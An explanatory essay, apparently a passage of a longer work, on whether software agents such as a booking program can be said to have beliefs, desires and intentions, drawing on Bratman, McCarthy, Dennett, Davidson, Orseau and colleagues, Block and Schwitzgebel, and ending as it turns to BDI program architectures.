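# Beliefs, Desires and Intentions in Software Agents, and the Problem of Representing Human Ones

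## Belief, desire, intention and the software agent

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and acting on its surroundings. Users often say that an agent believes, wants or intends something, just as they would say of each other, and this helps them guess what it will do next. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such statements claim about people. The argument about software is newer, and it has become practical now that agents book travel, file expenses and write code.

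Suppose a traveller asks a booking program to get her from Lisbon to Vienna by Friday evening, and later tells a colleague, "It thinks the morning flight is full and it wants to rebook me. It's going to do it at noon unless I object." She makes a different claim with each verb. If the program *thinks* the flight is full, something in it takes the flight to be full and could be wrong, as it would be if the airline had released two seats a minute ago. If it *wants* to rebook her, it favours that outcome and will tend to act to bring it about. If it is *going to* rebook her at noon, the choice is closed for the time being and she can plan her day around it.

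She may not mean any of this literally, just as people don't when they say that a car doesn't want to start on a cold morning. But her remark is harder to dismiss, because her colleague can use it to work out what will happen next and what might change it.

### Belief and desire

This everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and intentions is called folk psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so anyone who knows both facts expects him to stay away, without needing to know anything about his brain. The traveller reasons about her program in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires the intentional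 stance.

Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short. On the view that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made standard, an attitude relates a subject to a proposition, which is the content that a sentence expresses. Galileo believed that the earth moves. He would have said so in Italian, but an English speaker who agrees with him believes the same proposition, which is true if and only if the earth moves. Different attitudes can also share one proposition. A standby passenger fears that the morning flight is full, the airline hopes that it is, and the program, if the traveller is right, believes that it is. The notion of a proposition has remained in use despite disagreement about what propositions are. Frege put them outside both space and the mind, and by 1918 Russell was dismissing them as "curious shadowy things".

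If a belief and a desire can have the same content, they must differ in some other way, usually said to be their direction of fit. The usual example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern philosophy of action. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if list and basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket and the detective corrects the list. A belief is like the detective's list because it is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and otherwise the belief is at fault. A desire is like the shopper's list because it is satisfied if the world comes to be as desired, and a mismatch leaves it unsatisfied but not false.

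The distinction suggests a test for the booking program. If the airline reports a free seat on the morning flight and the program's entry "morning flight full" changes to match, that entry behaves like the detective's list. If the evening flight also fills up, and the entry "passenger in Vienna by Friday evening" stays while the program starts searching for a train, that entry behaves like the shopper's list.

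In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue against defining the two states by direction of fit. Beliefs and desires do not literally aim at anything, so the metaphor needs explaining. The obvious explanation, that people revise their beliefs to fit the world but try to change the world to fit their desires, does not match how people always behave. A stubborn man keeps a belief despite the evidence, and a disappointed one drops a desire as soon as he sees that he can't have the thing. Direction of fit is safer as a first way of sorting attitudes than as a full account of belief or desire.

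Desire raises a further difficulty because theorists disagree about what it takes to have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory says that dispositions to act are the only essential feature. On this theory, Nora wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea usually accompany the desire but are not part of it. Rival theories emphasize something other than dispositions to act, or require something in addition to them. So two people can agree about everything the booking program does and still disagree about whether it wants to rebook anyone, because they hold different theories of human desire.

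Views of representation divide in a similar way. A representation is a state that stands for something and can get it right or wrong, as a fuel gauge can. Shea's *Representation and Agency* contrasts two views of representation in AI agents. On one, representing a goal means displaying a certain pattern of behaviour. On the other, it requires real internal states that stand for things and that the system uses in its calculations. A critic of the traveller's remark would therefore have to say whether the program lacks the behaviour or the internal states.

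### Intention

"It's going to do it at noon" seems to report more than a belief and a desire, but many philosophers once denied that there was anything more to report. On Donald Davidson's 1963 view, a man who raises his arm with the intention of hailing a cab wants a cab, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and raises it because of that desire and belief. Intention is then a relation between an action and a belief-desire pair. This view has trouble with intentions that have not yet led to any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book. Davidson later accepted that such "pure intending" needed a different treatment.

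The best-known alternative is the planning theory of Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans and held that they play three roles that no combination of beliefs and desires plays.

An intention settles the question of what to do. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes Bratman's example of intending to go to a place called Tanner later in the day. Bratman treats the question of whether to go as closed, and goes when the time comes if nothing interferes. Even a very strong desire leaves the question open. The traveller might want the evening flight more than any other and still be comparing fares. If she likes two flights equally, desire cannot break the tie, but she can still settle on one.

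An intention also resists reconsideration. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. He might switch if he deliberated again, but that would take time, and he may have made other plans around the theatre. If the gain from switching doesn't outweigh the time and disruption of reconsidering, it is reasonable to buy the ticket, even though fresh deliberation would have led him to choose the concert. But if he had learned that he could not get in at all, rationality would require him to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend what he believes he cannot do.

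An intention also filters further options. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering its price. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these two. Desires do not exclude one another in this way. In an earlier paper, *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today while knowing that there is no time for both. It would be irrational for him to *intend* both while knowing this.

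Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding each matter as it arises. People have limited time and attention for deliberation, and they need to coordinate with their own later selves and with others (a traveller's wife, for example, has to know when to meet his plane). Neither reason applies only to human beings. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the theory to software as a BDI architecture, a program design with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions.

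Bratman's theory also separates intending to do something from doing it intentionally. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, each with a target to hit. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but he tries for both to improve his chances of hitting one. He hits the first through skill, and surely hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the second, and so intended two things he knew to be incompatible. Yet his strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that particular thing. Similarly, evidence that a program did something on purpose, if there is any, does not by itself show that the program had a plan to do it.

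The theory has critics. Some philosophers still try to analyze intention as a combination of desire and belief about means. Others think that intention must involve a belief about what one will do, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. Followers of Anscombe deny that intention is a mental state. They think that someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is, in a minimal sense, already in the process of visiting it.

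Much of the criticism concerns rationality. Suppose a habit of sticking to plans is beneficial overall. If that benefit justifies each act of sticking to a plan, a foolish decision creates a reason to carry it out. If it does not, people have good reason to keep up an irrational habit. Bratman later answered that rationality only requires people to avoid certain combinations, such as intending an end while refusing the means they believe necessary, and that they can also meet this requirement by dropping the end. Makowski objects that people in unstable surroundings constantly drop plans without reconsidering them, and he thinks a theory of planning needs a norm of flexibility, which he calls plasticity, as well as a norm of stability. These objections concern why intentions should bind anyone and what intentions are made of. They do not undermine the three roles as a description of what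 intentions do. The roles also have the advantage that we can look for them in behaviour.

### How a language model becomes a software agent

Most programs now described in this vocabulary contain a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) heard several speakers at a conference use the word "agent" without defining it, and welcomed the definition given by Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

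In the traveller's case, the ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, might begin the loop by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, the traveller's request, stored notes from earlier trips (she dislikes dawn departures) and a list of tools such as a seat search and a payment form. The model generates a request for a seat search. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The result shows no seats in the morning, so the model generates a request to search evening flights, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the program needs her approval. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails. Its *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a program that files expenses, with one rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars and another never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation.

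The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Phronix* (2026) explains that the model samples a new answer each time, and that any information it needs from earlier calls must be put back into a prompt of limited length. Memory in such a program therefore depends mostly on what the harness stores and which parts of it are returned to the prompt.

This makes it unclear where to look for the program's attitudes. The belief that the morning flight is full might be the line of text showing no seats, the network's activations (its temporary numerical states) while it processes that line, or something that belongs only to the system as a whole. The problem is sharper for intentions. If the program decides at 10:00 to rebook at noon, the plan has to last two hours, through a series of calls to the model. A person who writes a plan in a diary usually also remembers having decided on it. The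 model retains nothing between calls, so either the prompt includes a note of the plan or the model works it out again each time.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes what it calls the standard theory, on which a being acts when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way. "In the right way" rules out cases like that of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Some theorists use a weaker notion of agency that requires no mental states. They count bacteria as agents because bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves alive.

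In commerce and everyday life, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal, as travel agents and literary agents do. According to Willison, people outside the technical field still tend to compare software agents to travel agents or employees, whereas developers use the term for the loop. He considered adding to his own definition that a user sets the goal, but left it out because in some systems another model sets it.

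Something can be an agent in one sense without being one in the other. A hiker who turns back because she thinks a storm is coming acts on her own attitudes and for nobody else. An auction site's automatic bidder acts on a buyer's behalf, raising his offer in small steps up to a limit he has set, but hardly anyone supposes that it wants the item. A human travel agent is an agent in both senses, and her own desires can differ from what she does for a client. She may rebook a client's trip even though all she wants is to go home.

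"It wants to rebook me" could therefore mean that the program has a desire of its own, or only that it is acting on the traveller's. The first reading raises the question of whether machines have beliefs, desires and intentions at all, and what evidence would show that they do. On the second reading, the program can serve the traveller's wishes only as well as it represents them, whether by a formula, a model fitted to her past choices or a simulation of her. It is not obvious that human attitudes can be represented in any of these ways.

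Economists have a theory of what goes wrong in delegation when the delegate has interests and information that the principal does not share, and lawyers have rules about what a delegate owes. Both developed their ideas with human delegates in mind, who want things for themselves and can agree to terms. Whether the theory and rules fit a booking program depends partly on whether the program is like a person in those respects, and partly on whether the theory and rules require that resemblance.

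## Ascribing beliefs and goals from the outside

The traveller from Lisbon has never seen her booking program's code. She tells her colleague what it believes and wants based on what it has done so far, and he can check her claim only against what it does next. Interpretationists think this is enough. On their view, to have attitudes is to behave in ways that attitudes best explain, so the two of them are not guessing at some further fact hidden in the machine. Interpretationists need rules for telling good ascriptions from bad ones, since otherwise their view would imply that every kettle wants to boil.

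### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed such rules, although he also let the interpreter look inside the machine. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. For example, he asked under what conditions a customer would be right to complain that a machine knows he wants a seat to Boston and could give him one, but won't.

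McCarthy's hardest case was a program whose complete listing we have. Anyone with the listing can in principle work out what the program will do by simulating it, without any concept of belief. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway. First, the listing does not show the program's current state, and the little an observer can learn about that state may be easiest to express as a belief or a goal. Second, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the surroundings that nobody has. Third, no finite number of simulations can establish a general statement, such as that the program never pays for a flight it believes to be full. Fourth, people find beliefs and goals easier to understand than code. Fifth, these beliefs and goals are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so someone repairing the program can diagnose a false belief first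 and then look for the few lines that produced it. Sixth, the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy gives an example from his own heating system. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each of these descriptions places the fault in a different part of the system.

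All six reasons concern the limits of the observer. An engineer with unlimited time and perfect instruments would not need to ascribe beliefs, so the reasons show that doing so is useful but not that the ascriptions are true. McCarthy addressed truth separately by asking what kind of definition a word like "belief" can have.

### Definition relative to an approximate theory

McCarthy illustrated his answer with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other thinks he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the problem was his knees. McCarthy thought they could settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier can change the bend of his knees and the placement of his weight independently. Neither needs to imagine a whole alternative world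 in which the pupil did something else.

The same is true of numerical examples. Suppose a quantity *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. It is 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are still 1. Within this small theory, it is true that if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5. In the real world, someone could object that whatever raised *x* would also have raised *y*.

McCarthy described the general case with a detailed theory T, in which the world has a state *s*, and an approximate theory T′, in which it has a simpler state *s*′. T′ applies only in some states of the world. Where it applies, some *s*′ corresponds to *s*, and certain quantities in the two theories agree. But T′ can also contain quantities that match nothing natural in T. These have meaning only inside T′ and cannot be defined more precisely than T′ permits.

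He thought many mental concepts work like this. For instance, a machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply that test to the booking program, we have to imagine changing its intention to rebook while leaving its beliefs about seats alone. There may be no physical state of the computer that differs from the present one only in that intention, but there is such a state in the approximate theory, because the theory lists beliefs and intentions separately. So whether the rebooking was deliberate can have a definite answer within the theory, even among people who disagree about whether to accept the theory. They would have to settle that disagreement by how well the theory fits everything else the program does.

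### A test for belief, and a thermostat

For a machine of known structure, McCarthy wrote B(*s*, *p*) to mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when in state *s*. The sentence belongs to the observer's language, and the machine need not contain it in any form. It is easy to make up a B for one machine, but McCarthy thought no single formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine in every world.

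McCarthy therefore introduced a second-order predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. B is good if it ascribes to M the beliefs we would expect M to have, which can be false. β can be used to judge a proposed B but not to produce one. Where several Bs are good, McCarthy counted the machine as believing *p* only if all of them ascribe that belief to it.

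McCarthy tested his criteria for ascribing beliefs on a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Under his belief predicate, B, the thermostat can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its goal is that the room should be OK.

| McCarthy's criterion for a good B | The thermostat |
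|---|---|
| The beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs | Nothing to test, since it does no reasoning |
| They change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or messages, and not too fast | They follow the measured temperature |
| They are as consistent as possible | No conflict among the three |
| With the goals, they make the behaviour rational | It heats when it believes the room too cold and stops when it believes it too hot |
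| What the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless it is lying | It sends only commands |
| Where appropriate, they include beliefs about itself | It has none |
| They are as few and as stable as the behaviour allows | Three are enough, unless we want to describe errors in the thermometer |

McCarthy concluded that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate and modestly useful. Nobody needs to do it to understand a thermostat, but it shows what different thermostats have in common. The same three beliefs describe one that contains a bending metal strip and one that contains a digital sensor. McCarthy would still ascribe them to a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut, because a repairer would want to know that it still registers the cold.

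He strictly limited the beliefs he ascribed to the thermostat. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language.

### Dennett's three stances

McCarthy was mainly concerned with which beliefs a machine has, while Daniel Dennett was more interested in when it is useful to speak of beliefs at all. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

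A player taking the physical stance would use the laws of nature to predict the machine's future states from its current physical state. This would work in principle but take far too much work, and people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. A player taking the design stance would use the program or the wiring diagram and assume that every part does its job, so the prediction fails if a part malfunctions. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

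The player can instead take the intentional stance. He assumes that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information, such as where the pieces stand and perhaps that its opponent has a weakness for trading knights for bishops. He then expects it to make the most rational move. He will be wrong if the program has a flaw that makes it play badly, and he can't foresee that by thinking about good chess. One person can use all three stances on the same machine: the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

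Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought the worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs was misplaced, because someone who prefers to speak of information and goal-specifications will make exactly the same predictions. McCarthy largely agreed, but he thought Dennett had been too generous to the chess programs of the day, whose beliefs almost always concerned particular positions. None of them could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn worth putting under pressure. That limitation explained many of their mistakes, so an interpreter who takes belief seriously has to be able to identify the beliefs a program lacks.

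### Attitudes as real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test of when a pattern is really there, in reply to critics who complained that a convenient way of making predictions is not the same as a fact. He printed frames of 900 dots, each black or white. Transmitting a frame of random dots takes 900 bits, because no description is shorter than listing every dot. But if the dots form ten rows that alternate ten black and ten white, with a few stray dots, one can transmit the rule and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so a frame with twenty exceptions takes about 200 bits plus the rule. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if no one has thought of that description.

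Dennett then moved to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. This rule is the whole physics of that world, so an observer can use it to predict every cell without error. A grid of some ten trillion cells could also hold a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognises the computer can often predict the next burst of cells by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction is riskier, because the chess program may be poor or debris may drift in and break the machine. But it saves an enormous amount of calculation, and Dennett thought we save as much when we expect a man to duck because he sees a brick coming.

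Ascribing beliefs differs from astrology, in which people also see elaborate patterns, because it helps predict what happens. Dennett observed that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them. His position, which he called mild realism, is that beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs were sentences written in the brain, will find this too weak. Dennett replied that a neat pattern in behaviour can come from many small, untidy causes rather than from a neat internal process.

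### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Like Dennett, Donald Davidson thought that the pattern is there in behaviour for an interpreter to find, but he stressed that a single piece of behaviour reveals little. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (Posłajko, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which a woman who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in joyfully because she likes cold water or wants to show British fortitude. Her behaviour is evidence of a belief only given a desire, and vice versa. Davidson therefore required an interpreter to assign beliefs and desires together, along with the meanings of the person's words if she speaks.

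Even then, absurd ascriptions can fit the behavior. Suppose someone claims that in a cold room the thermostat believes the room is hot and wants it hotter still, while in a hot room it believes the room is cold and wants it colder. These ascriptions predict every click of the switch. They are bad because they make all the thermostat's beliefs false, in a way that its sensor would not explain. Davidson ruled out such schemes with a principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to treat others as largely consistent and right about their surroundings. McCarthy's criteria of consistency and observation serve the same purpose, as does Dennett's assumption of rationality.

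Posłajko draws a more sceptical conclusion from the cold sea example. If nearly any behaviour is compatible with a belief, then knowing that someone holds it barely helps us predict what she will do. This is a fair point about single beliefs, but it has less force against a whole set of beliefs and desires. If the traveller's colleague knows both that the program believes the morning flight is full and that it wants her in Vienna by Friday, he can rule out most of what it might do next.

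### Agents, devices and odds

Dennett left the choice of stance to convenience. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they predict its outputs directly from its inputs, and as an agent if they predict its outputs from a goal and the assumption that it pursues the goal fairly well. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule, by which each gains credibility in proportion to how probable it made the observed behaviour:

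P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a delivery robot finds its way blocked in ten trials and reroutes to the same loading bay in nine of them. Under the agent hypothesis, it is heading for the bay and takes the correct detour with probability 0.9. Under the device hypothesis, it turns left or right at random, and only one direction leads to the bay, so it reaches the bay with probability 0.5. The probability of this record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under the agent hypothesis, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the device hypothesis. The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by about 40 to 1, so with equal priors the probability that the robot is an agent is about 97.5 per cent. An observer who initially thought a device was a hundred times more likely would still favour the device hypothesis, by about 2.5 to 1.

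The result depends heavily on the rival explanation. A robot that merely turns towards a radio beacon might also reach the bay nine times out of ten if the beacon stands there, and against that device the odds are even. The assumed success rate of 0.9 is also suspiciously close to the observed result. Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing a rate by averaging over every possible error rate, which lowers the agent's figure to 1/110 and the odds to about 9 to 1.

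The devices can also learn from the record. If all ten obstacles look the same to the robot, a device that tends to turn one way in front of that obstacle also scores 1/110, and the agent's advantage disappears. If each obstacle looks different, the device has to start learning afresh every time, so it still scores 1/1024 and the agent keeps its 9 to 1 advantage. Repeated success is therefore weak evidence of a goal when the situation is always the same, and much better evidence when the situations differ and a single goal fits them all. Even then, the odds only compare two ways of predicting the robot, and don't show whether anything inside it represents the bay.

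Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by a little under a thousand to one. They also strongly favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it could have done so in 36, because the route was hard to explain by simple reactions. A triangle that switched from one balloon to another halfway counted as an agent only if the agent description allowed for changes of goal.

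Two of the results call for caution. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals the method considered. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although neither description fitted well. The probabilities only compare the descriptions included, so a description can receive a high probability even when it fits poorly.

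A more basic difficulty is that a planner is itself a program that turns inputs into outputs. If the list of devices contains all possible programs, it also contains every agent, though with a somewhat longer description. The extra length is fixed, so it limits how far the odds can favour "agent", however long the record of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions for the computing time they need. This may penalize devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose a further penalty on agents to compensate. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and means of calculation. The method adds to Dennett's account a way for someone else to check the result once the observer has stated both.

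We can also intervene instead of just watching. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. We could move the loading bay, leave the beacon where it was, and let the robot learn that the bay has moved. If it keeps driving to the beacon, the bay was not its goal. A record of past trips may not reveal this. But the definition includes the word "aware", so whoever applies it has to ascribe a belief to the robot before testing for a goal.

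### Is the ascription too cheap?

Many people feel that an account on which thermostats have beliefs must be mistaken, and John Searle counted the example against the whole approach. The 1994 survey *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes an even simpler case from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. We can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. The switch will never behave in a way that contradicts this description.

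Shoham answers that the description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical one. Orseau and colleagues' informal examples fit this answer. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, while Newton's laws explain this directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. But the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win.

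The answer is a problem if it makes belief depend on ignorance. In the survey's rough formulation, the more we know about a system, the less we need such explanations. But it would be odd if a machine lost its beliefs when an engineer learned how it worked. Dennett's test avoids this problem because it requires only that a shorter description exist, regardless of what anyone knows. McCarthy accepted ascribing beliefs to simple systems, but only a few beliefs to each. Ascribing three beliefs to a thermostat is harmless as long as nobody also credits it with everything else that a human believer has.

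### When several ascriptions fit

McCarthy expected that rival sets of beliefs would rarely satisfy his criteria equally well. He compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher, where the codebreaker never proves that a solution is the only one but rarely finds another unless the message is very short. He argued that if radically different ascriptions often fitted equally well, we would notice this with people we know.

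A thermostat does so little that more than one set of beliefs fits its behavior. McCarthy could not decide whether to give it three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) or one belief about the actual temperature and another about the right one. Acquaintances are an easy case because we share a language and a biology with them, but researchers have proved that even in this case a person's choices do not by themselves determine her preferences.

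Davidson was untroubled by rival interpretations because he thought of them as like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could really disagree. In *Real Patterns* he imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella using different schemes. Both schemes predict her behavior well over the years, and Brown and Jones each treat their own scheme's failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones may have been right in just as many of their other disagreements, and their records need not show which scheme describes her real beliefs. Dennett concluded that there could be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He still thought a scheme becomes less credible if its defender has to explain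 her death by saying, for example, that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

If both schemes are good but only Brown's gives Ella a certain belief, then she does not have that belief under McCarthy's rule that all good ascriptions must agree. Someone may accept this about a thermostat but find it incredible about Ella, usually on the grounds that she would know what she was thinking. That reason appeals to her inner life, which neither Brown nor Jones was describing.

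### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant as a counterexample to any account on which the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person does, but only by looking up its replies, and Block concluded that the only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

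One reply is that nobody could build Block's lookup machine. If a judge has only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns requires about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Any real machine that converses well must be producing its answers in some more compact way, so good conversation remains evidence of something more interesting than a lookup. But this doesn't refute Block's argument, which is about what thinking *is* and only requires the machine to be conceivable.

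Dennett's account seems bound to count the machine as a believer, because a description in terms of beliefs and goals is far shorter than the table, which is like the frame transmitted dot by dot. McCarthy wanted changes in belief to match changes in a machine's internal state, but an interpreter could meet that requirement by assigning beliefs to places in the table. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the machine a believer therefore has to add a condition, either on how the machine produces its behaviour or on what it is like to be the machine.

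### Schwitzgebel, belief\* and the thickness of a mind

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on its brain states or deep architecture. He notes that if outward behaviour alone counted, a block of balsa wood that always acted like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous would find them hideous. He therefore also counts dispositions to feel and think. Someone who believes the dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so and to refuse to wear them, but also to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste. On this view, belief is like extraversion, which we ascribe to people regardless of how their neurons produce it.

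Schwitzgebel argues that we want the word "belief" for a pattern of dispositions and feelings, whatever inner architecture produces it. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions and feelings but a different inner architecture, so purists say he only "schmelieves" it. We would need a word for what the two have in common, and it would be the more useful word, since we seldom know anyone's architecture. Critics object that a scientific account should examine that architecture. Schwitzgebel answers that this would produce a science of human or mammalian belief, and would prejudge whether anything built differently has beliefs.

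Because he counts conscious experience as part of the surface, a machine without any is at best an in-between case of a believer. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and people will want to talk about what robots believe in the meantime. He therefore defines belief\*, which is like belief but doesn't require conscious experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, often relies on it where it is relevant, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions, and stays with it unless given contrary evidence.

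When he tried this on the models of early 2025, Paris was a good case but the periodic table was not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for the element two places to the right of manganese. It first answered iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. Those models are now far out of date, but such instability bears on any claim about what language models want or intend. The example shows that the test should be applied one topic at a time, without assuming a sharp line between a belief\* and an unstable answer.

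A nursing robot that keeps pills in a certain drawer illustrates the test. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it goes to the old drawer at pill time, says they should be there, and starts searching. People will say that it thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects them to eventually stop qualifying "belief" with an asterisk, and the word's meaning to change accordingly.

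He invited the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko to agree. Posłajko also thinks that we ascribe beliefs on superficial grounds and that such ascriptions can be true, although he thinks ordinary speakers wrongly imagine an inner cause behind each belief. But he does not want every fluent machine to count as a believer. He points out that even Dennett, who defended the idea of artificial believers for decades, eventually called the language models of 2023 "counterfeit people". A superficialist cannot exclude these models because of their inner workings, so Posłajko looks instead at the range of their outward dispositions. His example is a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner, which answers questions, argues for its answers and uses them to reach goals that someone else has set. Schwitzgebel might count it as a believer if it were consistent enough. Posłajko thinks it would still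 lack the other dispositions that normally accompany beliefs, because nothing it does gives us a reason to ascribe motivations or plans of its own.

He adds that, if belief has no hidden essence, people should also ask whether calling robots believers would serve people's own social and moral aims. That is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on what a robot can do. His demand for plans does concern a robot's abilities, and programmers can meet at least part of it by giving a machine a store of plans and rules for sticking to them.

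## Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Programmers have been giving machines plans, and rules for sticking to them, since the 1980s. A program with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture has three labelled stores, one each for beliefs, desires and intentions. An engineer can therefore read the program's attitudes directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Whether the labels are accurate depends on what the stores do in the program.

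### Where the design came from

In the mid-1980s Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, at the research institute SRI International in California, developed the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS. They used it to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's small thrusters. Mission controllers wrote more than a hundred procedures for it, and in simulator tests it tracked over a thousand facts about the thrusters. IRMA, the design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, dates from the same decade.

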